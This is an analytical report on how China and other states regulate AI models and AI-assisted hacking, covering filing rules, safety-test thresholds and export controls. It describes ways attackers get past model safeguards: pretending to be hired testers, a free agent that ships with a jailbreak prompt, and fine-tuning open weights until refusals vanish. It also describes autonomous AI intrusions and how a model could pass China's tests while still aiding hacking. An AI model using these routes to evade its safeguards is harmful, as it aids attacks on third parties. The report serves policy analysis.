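# State regulation of AI models and of hacking with AI, in China and elsewhere, and how far it limits misuse

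## How AI is used for hacking, and where a state can intervene

Hacking means breaking into a computer system, damaging it or spying on it without the owner's permission. Hackers have long automated parts of this with scripts, and over the past two years they have used artificial intelligence (AI) for more and more of it. Governments regulate this use of AI by placing duties on model providers, the companies that develop an AI model or offer it to users, and by banning and punishing hacking itself. China, the European Union and the United States all do both, in different forms.

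China's government supervises AI closely, while Western researchers accuse it of hacking other countries. Public-facing AI services there must pass a government security review and register before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, wrote in September 2026 that AI was "drastically lowering the technical barriers and costs" of cyberattacks. He did not mention China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. A small team in California gave China a concrete reason to worry when it said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

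### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists call the stages of an intrusion the attack chain. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what machines the target has on the internet and what software they run. He then looks for a flaw in that software or in the way it was set up. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and so has not fixed, is called a zero-day. Next he exploits the flaw by running code that uses it to gain access. The first machine he reaches often holds little of value, so he moves through the network, collecting passwords, until he finds something valuable. Then he steals or destroys the data.

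A chatbot can help with any of this by answering questions, while an AI agent can do the work itself. An agent is a language model with tools, a memory and a loop in which it plans, acts, reads the result and adapts. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes how such agents find flaws. The agent surveys the software, narrows the search to one part, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong there and tests it. If the test fails, the agent drops the hypothesis or gathers more evidence and tries again. The same loop suits the other stages. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) sets out a scheme in which agents scan and identify systems, write the exploit, move from machine to machine inside the network and coordinate the removal of data.

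Until very recently, it was unclear how much of the attack chain AI could manage alone. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI could support attackers at several steps but, as quoted by TechInformed, "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Tests soon weakened that finding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and a version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

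*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack outside the laboratory that used a system Google's analysts named exploit_agent. The system compares the code of widely used software before and after a patch, infers the flaw from the difference, writes an exploit and runs it against systems that have not yet been patched. Google's analysts believe that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion.

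Most misuse is still simpler than that. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used the company's models to write malware and only 54 to move through a network.

The most important change for regulation may be that AI makes attacks cheaper. Writing an exploit costs roughly the same whether ten organisations run the software or ten million, so attackers used to concentrate on popular products. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents cut this fixed cost, which makes small, badly maintained systems worth attacking. Recent incidents fit this argument. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that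 attackers are finding old kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, rather than exploiting new kinds.

### The people involved

Very different people can send a model the same request. A private user may be a curious student or a thief. An employee of a security firm breaks into clients' systems with their permission and needs many of the same tools as a thief. State-linked hackers may be government contractors, salaried officers of a state service, or freelancers whom a government tolerates. The model provider supplies the tool to all these users and may never learn how they used it.

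These groups cannot be distinguished by their tools. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a freely available package for running attack agents. The law distinguishes them, at least on paper, by who gave permission. This works for the security firm, because its client can produce a contract, but it works badly for the contractor, because his permission comes from the state that would have to prosecute him.

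### Hosted access and open weights

A provider's options against an intruder depend mostly on where the model runs. With hosted access, the user sends each request to the provider's computers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can check who the customer is, store and filter the requests, refuse to answer and close the account. It can also change the model later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI returned to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

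An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run on their own machine. The provider never sees the requests, so it can't log them or ban the people who make them. Users can leave out any filter, because it is a separate program. Refusals are harder to remove because training builds them into the weights, but users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, until it stops refusing. The best methods for resisting this withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). No one can recall the copies already downloaded, and when Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

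The difference between open-weight and hosted models is real, but people can overstate it. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes hardware and expertise, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the risk from those models mainly to well-resourced actors. Open models are also some months behind the best hosted ones.

Hosting a model does not fully prevent its misuse. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) lists stolen credentials among the ways attackers obtain AI, and when a hacker uses them, the provider's log records the account holder's name instead of the hacker's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because researchers have also removed the safeguards from a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning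 services do carry this risk, but a host can inspect a training job and shut it down, which nobody can do when a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Five points at which a rule can act

Lin, a hypothetical computer science student at a Chinese university, is competent and short of money. He wants to hack a delivery company and sell its customer records. A state can try to stop him at five points.

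A state can intervene earliest during training and testing, by requiring providers to keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and test what it will do. Filtering the data has worked in some studies of biological risks. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether it would work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on so much of the same knowledge. So the model that Lin uses will probably still contain the knowledge needed to break in. A trained refusal would stop him if he asked bluntly, but it would be less effective if he claimed that the company had hired him to test its security, or if he used DeepSeek Harness, a free agent that comes with a ready-made prompt for getting past a model's safety limits (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Testing alone stops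 nobody, but it lets the provider and the regulator see, before release, what the model will do.

The second point at which a state can intervene is a model's release. A regulator can require an assessment and registration, known in China as filing, before a service opens, or it can forbid the provider to publish the weights. Lin can run a strong model in his dormitory only if its weights become available, but he can then keep them for good, even if they are available for only a week.

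If Lin uses a hosted model instead, rules on access matter, such as identity checks, logs, blocked requests and bans. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic automatically blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft on its most capable models, and requires users to go through a verification programme for riskier requests that a defender might also make. Lin has no security job to show and loses his account. He then has to find another model, and would probably look to what the NCSC names as the usual supply for current attacks, "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Access rules would stop Lin if he gave up easily, or if the models left to him were too weak for the job.

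Criminal law is in practice the rule on the user's conduct, and it applies whichever model he picks, including one with open weights. The difficulty is catching him. The NCSC calls today's attack agents noisy and easy to detect. The Hacker News, summarising an Italian government bulletin, reports that each action on its own looks like normal traffic, and that only the origin, frequency and order of the requests reveal the attack. Both can be true, because a thousand ordinary-looking requests in a minute are noisy. But detecting an attack does not identify the attacker. Switzerland confirmed five attacks by AI agents in November 2026, four of them successful, and it is not known who was behind them. Whether Lin is caught also depends on where his victim is. The Chinese police have a complainant at hand if the delivery company is in Guangzhou, but French investigators need Chinese help if it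 is in Lyon.

The last point at which a state can intervene is export, where rules can cover weights, hosted services or the chips that run them. A Chinese ban on sending weights abroad would hinder a student in Brazil but not Lin, who is already in China. An American rule that kept American hosted models out of China could deny Lin the strongest tools and leave him with Chinese ones. Neither rule achieves much once a developer in a third country has published the weights of a similarly capable model.

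### What it would mean for a rule to constrain misuse

A rule limits misuse if there is less offensive use of AI than there would have been without it, after counting displacement. Displacement happens when offenders lose access to one tool, provider, country or target and switch to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule leads a provider to ban 100 hackers, of whom 60 switch to open-weight models, 10 buy access from a reseller and 30 give up. The provider can truthfully report 100 bans, but the rule has stopped only 30 hackers, plus any damage the other 70 fail to do because their new tools are worse. Similarly, if a hacker attacks Lyon instead of Guangzhou, Chinese crime figures improve but total offensive use stays the same.

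The main difficulty in judging whether a rule has reduced misuse is that nobody can observe how much there would have been without it. Comparing one year with the next is a poor substitute while the models keep improving, because misuse can rise even when a rule is useful. Even the trend is hard to read. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws on 3 November 2026, but that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements can be true if some hackers had merely begun to do with AI what they previously did without it.

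A rule can reduce offensive use by four routes, and each needs something different to be true.

- Denial of the tool works if the hacker cannot get a model good enough for his purpose anywhere else.
- Detection works if a provider, a victim or the police notice him early enough to interrupt him.
- Deterrence by punishment works on people who have not yet been caught, and only if they expect to be.
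- Redirection gives skilled people approved work, such as a job in a security firm or paid searches for flaws with the owner's consent. It works if they would otherwise have hacked illegally and do not carry on in the evenings.

This scheme works less well on state-linked hackers, because their own government does not want to punish them for hacking on its behalf and foreign police can rarely reach them. Redirection may even be counterproductive. If Lin's approved job turns out to be with a contractor to the MSS, Lin will have moved from stealing at home to spying abroad, which does not count as a reduction by the test above. A foreign provider can still slow such people down by denying them access, as long as their employer has nothing equally good to give them.

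### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this works.

- Legal texts show what providers and users must do. They do not show that anyone does it.
- Enforcement records show which rules officials apply. Regulators choose what to publish, and a private warning to a company leaves no public trace.
- Laboratory tests measure what a model can or will do on request. The conditions are artificial: in the AISI's trials of Mythos Preview the testers supplied explicit instructions and access, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* points out.
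- Prosecutions reveal who did what, in detail, but only for the hackers whom police caught. Studies of deterrence have to estimate crimes that did not happen.
- AI companies' incident reports come closest to watching misuse directly, and they cover only the company's own customers. Anthropic picked its 832 accounts because it knew enough about them to classify their methods. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. A hacker who runs an open-weight model at home appears in no such report.
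- Leaks and indictments give a rare view into the workplaces where people hack for a state. Somebody selected each leak for a reason, and an indictment sets out one side's case before a court has heard the other.

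## What Chinese rules require of model providers

China has no general AI statute. Model providers there must follow several sets of rules that officials introduced between 2022 and 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, drafted most of them. The CAC was already policing what people publish online when it began regulating AI, and it still regulates a chatbot largely as a publisher. Its rules cover what a model may write in much more detail than what a user might do with the answer.

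### Rules older than the chatbots

The oldest of these rules, the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC and three other agencies wrote them for the feeds and rankings of shopping, video and news apps, but the provisions also cover algorithms that generate content. They introduced a filing system, in which a company must submit its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report online within ten working days of launch. The regulator then has thirty working days to issue a filing number. A company that refuses to correct a breach risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000.

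Only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" have to file. Under rules from 2018, these include forums, chat groups, live streams and other services through which people can voice opinions or move each other to act. In practice the CAC also counts chatbots open to the public. A model that sorts parcels in a warehouse does not have to be filed.

The next rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for generated or altered media. Deepfakes prompted them, but the definition includes generated text, so they also bind chatbot companies. Article 6 forbids anyone to use such a service for illegal activities. Article 9 requires providers to verify each user's real identity, for instance by mobile number or identity card, and bars them from letting unverified users publish anything. Article 10 requires providers to review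 what users type and what the model returns, keep network logs, report illegal material, and warn or cut off the users responsible.

The identity check is the main problem for Lin, the student who wants to rob a delivery company. Chinese phone companies register every number to an identity document, so a login by phone can be traced to him. The check doesn't block his first request, but it makes him easier to find afterwards, and he may hesitate if he knows that. He can avoid it by using a borrowed or resold account, or by running an open-weight model on his own machine.

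### The Interim Measures

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued them, including the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police. The MSS was not one of the seven.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 22's definition of a provider includes companies that sell access only through an API (Library of Congress, 2023). DeepSeek is therefore a provider, and so is a two-person firm that offers the public its own chat interface to another company's model.

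*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the content duties in Article 4. A model must uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in commerce, respect individual rights and be adequately transparent and reliable. The duty to uphold core socialist values includes bans on inciting subversion or separatism, on terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and on false and harmful information. Hacking is not listed and can be covered only by a catch-all ban on other content that the law prohibits.

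Articles 7 and 8 require providers to train on data from lawful sources, respect copyright, obtain consent for personal data and give clear rules to the people who label the data. Neither requires them to remove hacking knowledge. Article 9 makes providers responsible for a model's output as producers of online content, a heavier responsibility than a platform has for what its users post. The next few articles cover minors, users' privacy, labels on images and video, and stable service.

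Article 14 is the rule that matters most for Lin. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user engaged in illegal activity must warn him, restrict his functions or end his service, keep the records and report him. Breaking into a delivery company's systems is a crime, so this second duty covers Lin even though the article does not mention hacking.

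Article 14's duties depend on what a provider "discovers", but the article doesn't set a standard for how hard the provider must look for intrusions or a deadline for reporting them. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to review what users type, but the CAC's concern there is illegal and harmful information. A company that checked every prompt for political slogans would probably comply even if it never checked for exploit code.

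The Measures don't themselves require providers to verify users' identities. The CAC's draft of April 2023 did, but the final version dropped the clause, presumably because the deep synthesis provisions and the Cybersecurity Law already imposed the duty. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep their logs for at least six months. Article 11 of the Measures slightly limits what providers can store, since it forbids them to collect personal data they don't need or to keep identifiable records unlawfully. A detective who suspects Lin within six months can expect to find a phone number and a record of his connections. He is less likely to find the prompts, because the law mentions only network logs.

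Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing. According to the Library of Congress, the April draft would have required the assessment for every service offered to the public, but the final text requires it only for services with the public-opinion attributes described above. Article 19 lets officials inspect a provider, which must then explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they reach mainland users without meeting the rules.

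The penalties are mild on paper. Article 21 of the final text sets no fine of its own, although the draft had proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Officials instead apply the penalties in the parent statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those provide none, officials may issue a warning, criticise the company publicly, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. For a large company, suspension is the main threat. Criminal prosecution also remains possible.

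Article 2 exempts a good deal as well. Companies, universities, research institutes and professional bodies may develop and use generative AI without any of these duties, provided they don't offer it to the mainland public. A laboratory can train a model on exploit code and try it out on its own network. A bank can give its staff a chatbot. A company in Shenzhen can sell a service only to customers in Brazil. (Publishing a model's weights raises separate questions of release and export control.)

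The exemption is sensible for a university, which could hardly do research if it had to file every experiment. But it also covers a contractor that uses a model on its own servers to break into foreign networks, because only its employees use the model. Other laws still apply to the contractor, but it is exempt from the duties meant to catch misuse early, which are to assess the model, watch its users and report them.

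### One model through filing

Suppose Yunhe, a fictional start-up in Hangzhou, has trained a chat model and wants to offer it to the public. It must complete the algorithm filing introduced in 2022 and a larger procedure for generative AI services, which the CAC built on Article 17.

1. Yunhe works out which procedure applies. A firm that merely calls another company's filed model through an API needs only a lighter registration with its provincial office. Yunhe trained its own model, so it has to file.
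2. It compiles banks of test questions and a list of sensitive keywords, tests the model or hires someone to do it, and writes a safety self-assessment.
3. It sends Zhejiang province's cyberspace office an application form, the self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for data labellers, the keyword list and the question banks. It also gives officials access to the model.
4. The provincial officials check the papers and put questions to the model. If they are satisfied they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again. Either office can send Yunhe back to fix something.
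5. The CAC enters the service on a public list with a filing number, and Yunhe must display the number and the model's name. It completes the algorithm filing separately.
6. After an important update, Yunhe assesses the model's safety again.

Yunhe can't lawfully launch until officials have approved the model, so the "filing" procedure is in practice a licence requirement rather than a notification. Hundreds of services have received approval.

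### What the model has to pass

The test in the second step follows the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction describes it as support for filing, and a company that wants a filing number has little reason to invent its own test. An earlier version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already had the same basic design, with a keyword library and two kinds of question bank. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the MPS helped to draft the final standard.

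An appendix names 31 risks in five groups. The provider must write at least 2,000 questions likely to make the model produce unsafe content, with a minimum number for each risk. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, again with minimums. The minimums for the first set add up to 1,130 questions, and the table shows shares of that total. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

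| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum content questions | Share of the minimums | Minimum refusal questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 35% | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 9% | 0 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | 12% | 0 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | 4% | 0 |

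None of the 31 risks is help with hacking, and the list does not mention malware, exploits or intrusion. A tester could include them under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", the last item in the first group, or perhaps under the items on national security, trade secrets and privacy, but does not have to. By contrast, testers must include at least 150 content questions on three plainly political items in the first group: subversion of state power, harm to national security and the national image, and separatism.

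To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, so it can pass with 100 unsafe answers in 1,000. The standard calls for two such checks with the same threshold, one by human reviewers and one by software.

Suppose Yunhe does more than the rules require and fills the residual category with 50 questions about hacking. That is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave Lin a working exploit every time would use up about 25 of its 100 permitted failures. It would fail on hacking alone only if the sample included more than 100 hacking questions, and so the bank more than 200.

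The refusal test is stricter, but the arithmetic is similar. Testers draw at least 300 questions, and the model must refuse 95% of them, so in a sample of 300 it can answer 15 and still pass. If 20 of the 500 questions concern hacking, the sample will include about 12 of them. The model could answer all 12, plus three others, and pass.

The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that one everyday answer in ten is unsafe. The test also measures the model's output before any filtering. Yunhe needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a filter might stop some of the unsafe answers. But the library only has to cover the first two groups of risks, so it may well contain nothing about hacking either. Officials could still ask about hacking in their own tests, whose content they do not publish.

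A separate clause could help Lin. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". If Lin asks how to steal a customer database, the model should clearly refuse. But if he says the delivery company has hired him to test its defences, his question no longer obviously invites illegal content, and on a literal reading the model should answer. The CAC presumably wants to stop companies from making their models refuse everything near a sensitive subject. Testers check for this with questions on topics such as Chinese history, ethnicity and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The list of topics does not include computer security, so a cautious provider could have its model refuse Lin without hurting its test result.

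The standard covers hackers mostly as a danger to the model. Providers must audit their code for flaws, check the model for hidden backdoors, and monitor inputs for attacks on it. These measures protect Yunhe from Lin but do little to protect the delivery company.

The rules on training data leave a similar gap. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information". Reviewers must also check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. But the standard defines such information mainly by the first four groups in the table, so a website full of exploits might not exceed the 5% limit.

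The clause on users is more promising. The provider must scan what people type, announce its rules, and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. It decides how many attempts lead to suspension, and could choose three a day or three hundred. With a modest change to its classifiers, a provider could use the same system to catch people who try to hack with its model, such as Lin, but the standard doesn't require this. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are in such a competitive industry.

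### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

The CAC's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025) ("Labelling Method for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence"). Providers must add labels that people can see or hear, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider. A user may ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep the record for at least six months.

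Labels could help against fraud that uses a cloned voice or a faked video call, if the criminal fails to remove them. They do very little against an intrusion, because exploit code works the same with or without a notice that AI wrote it, and the metadata are lost when Lin copies the code out of the chat window.

The most recent binding text also has the highest legal rank. China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The amendment had been in preparation since 2022, but legislators added its AI clause, Article 20, only between the first and second readings. The article's first paragraph commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision",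 as translated in Cowhig's *2026: Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (2026). The second paragraph encourages the use of AI for cyber defence.

The state is the subject of every sentence in Article 20, so the clause imposes no duty that Yunhe could breach. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose article Cowhig translated, values the clause because it puts into statute principles that had been scattered across regulations, which is a fair description. The clause gives the CAC a firmer basis for future rules, but it did not require any provider to change anything on 1 January.

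Other parts of the amended law have more force. The legislature raised the fines for a range of violations, up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, and the Interim Measures rely on this law for their penalties. An older clause forbids anyone to supply tools made specifically for intrusion, or to give technical support to people they know are attacking networks. This is the closest the binding texts come to a ban on helping hackers with AI. It would cover a company that sold an AI agent built for attacks, but it is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because the chatbot is not made for intrusion and the provider seldom knows what Lin is doing.

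The same law requires network operators to assist both the police and the state security organs. So the MSS can also obtain the identity records and logs that might expose Lin to the MPS.

### Guidance that does name hacking

Hacking with AI appears by name in documents that nobody has to follow. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe as non-binding. The standards committee TC260 and China's national computer emergency team published it in 2024 and revised it as version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework lists cyber weapons beside biological, chemical and nuclear ones, acknowledges that people can misuse open-source models, and proposes to grade risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. The CAC released a new version on 14 September 2026. It concentrates on agents and AI in robots and other machines, and treats loss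 of control as a core risk, but Martin points out that it is still guidance.

TC260 also issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A provider that followed them would look for Lin far more actively than the Interim Measures require.

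Some testing for hacking already takes place outside the filing procedure. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. GB/T 45654 does not require a test for this, although it is very close to what matters for a student like Lin.

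In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, also pledged to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with warning levels and upper limits for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. When a model approaches a warning level, its developer should add protective measures and oversight before continuing. Crossing an upper limit can lead to restrictions on the model's further development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for offensive hacking ability but has not published the results.

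Zhang and colleagues see the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on a model's capabilities. That seems generous, because the 90% threshold measures how often a model produces forbidden content, not whether it could take over a company network. A very capable model could pass as easily as a weak one. Their main recommendation, that regulators should require evaluations for catastrophic risks, implies that the present rules do not.

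Still, the guidance matters because it can become a national standard. GB/T 45654 grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and within two years companies were testing their models against the standard. The Governance Framework could develop in the same way, and adding hacking to the list of 31 risks would take no new law.

The rules for agents are less developed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from China, the United States, Europe, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven. None of them set out fully how to coordinate a shutdown or when the system might run again. In China, Article 14 of the Interim Measures lets a provider cut off a user, which stops an agent that depends on that provider's hosted model but not one that runs on Lin's laptop with downloaded weights.

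A general AI law might fill some of these gaps. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Legal scholars also circulated their own drafts. Courts have meanwhile dealt with particular harms. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes that address matters such as face-swapping and voice cloning.

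### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen, the head of the MSS, published his article on AI risks on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's own journal, according to Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. The Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives six risks in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces use fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
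2. Cyberattack and defence. AI speeds up the search for flaws and the writing of malware.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
4. Technological monopoly. Other countries restrict exports and keep their models closed.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data cause harm, and existing law often lags behind.
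6. Military affairs. AI changes how armies find and strike their targets.

Chen bases the article on Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security", as Cowhig (2026) translates it in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. That doctrine puts political security first as a matter of principle, so the order may not reflect likely damage, and Chen does not say that it is a ranking by size. The order does match the priorities of the filing test, which has compulsory questions on political content but none on hacking.

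In the paragraph on cyberattacks, Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as markers of the new stage. Stan notes that Chen gives no example of an attack. Chen describes the dangerous actors as "some countries and organizations" and the systems at risk as China's own critical infrastructure. He does not mention anyone like Lin, a Chinese user who attacks a Chinese company with a Chinese model. He comes closest to a domestic problem when he warns, in discussing espionage, about open-source agents such as the "lobster" tools that became popular in early 2026. He worries that outsiders could take control of the user's device or obtain the user's data.

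Chen did not mention China's own operations, although Martin reports that only days earlier Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to hunt for zero-days. The provider rules do not mention China's own operations either. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that catches a user breaking into a foreign ministry must report the user to the Chinese authorities. If the user works for the Ministry of State Security, the authorities already know, and the Measures do not require them to tell the victim.

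## China's controls on releasing and exporting model weights

The filing rules apply to services for the mainland public. Export law applies when a company lets the model itself leave China, whether by putting its weights on a download site or by installing it on a foreign customer's servers. Until October 2026, companies had little guidance on how export law applied to them. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of an AI start-up with business customers abroad recalls that smaller firms had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and held back for fear of getting it wrong.

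On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. Most of it is a draft proposal to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The ministries took comments until 15 November. But the announcement also requires exporters to register transfers of the same technologies, and that rule took effect on the day of publication.

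### The draft catalogue

The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. One part lists technologies that nobody may export from China, as CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 edition. A much longer part lists restricted technologies, for which exporters in practice need a licence. The October draft would put 14 technologies in the prohibited part and 26 in the restricted part. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

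According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft's annex would restrict any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or had capability at a "globally leading level". A note in the annex defines that level as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The conditions on compute and on parameters cover different models. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used for each fragment of text, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Suppose Yunhe, the fictional start-up in Hangzhou, trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are in use at once, on 30 trillion fragments. Training takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the compute threshold,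 but the model would still be restricted because of its parameter count.

Whether a model meets the ranking condition depends on how good its competitors are. A model ranked ninth would need a licence today but might not need one in the spring if several better models had appeared by then, even though it would still write exploits just as well.

The ministries don't name any models. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it with 1.6 trillion, though 荣 counts it among the world's top ten.

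According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft would also ban the export of large models trained on "core" data and restrict the export of those trained on "important" data, whatever their size. Chinese law calls data "core" if it bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy, and "important" if a leak could do serious but lesser harm.

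The draft has separate thresholds for agents. According to 荣, one way for an agent to become restricted is to break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the individual steps. This threshold is lower than it looks, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of steps and never retries completes all 20 in only about 12% of attempts. By the same rough arithmetic, Mythos Preview succeeded on more than 98% of the steps in AISI's simulated attack, so the draft would cover agents considerably weaker than Mythos Preview.

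### Malicious code and the search for flaws

Two of the items are hacking techniques. In a published interview of 16 October, the commerce ministry's spokesperson listed "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" among the proposed prohibitions. Mutation here means rewriting malware so that security software no longer recognises it. The spokesperson listed "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology" among the proposed restrictions, so a company could export it with a licence.

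The ministry's spokesperson said the prohibited technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". The spokesperson did not explain why the rule on finding flaws is milder. The most likely reason is that defenders also need to find flaws to repair them.

The prohibition's scope is less clear. Any strong general model can write some malware, and the spokesperson did not say whether such a model counts as technology for generating malicious code. If it did, the ministries would be banning the export of nearly every good Chinese model, despite promising in the same interview that most AI technology would stay free to export. So the item probably covers only systems built or specially trained to generate malicious code. It is unclear whether it also covers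 a general model whose refusals somebody has removed.

Both items concern export only. A security contractor in Chengdu could build a malware generator and attack a foreign ministry with it without transferring the technology to anyone. The prohibition would stop the contractor from selling the generator to a client in another country. (The old clause of the Cybersecurity Law against supplying intrusion tools might stop a sale inside China, if the police chose to apply it.)

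### The registration duty

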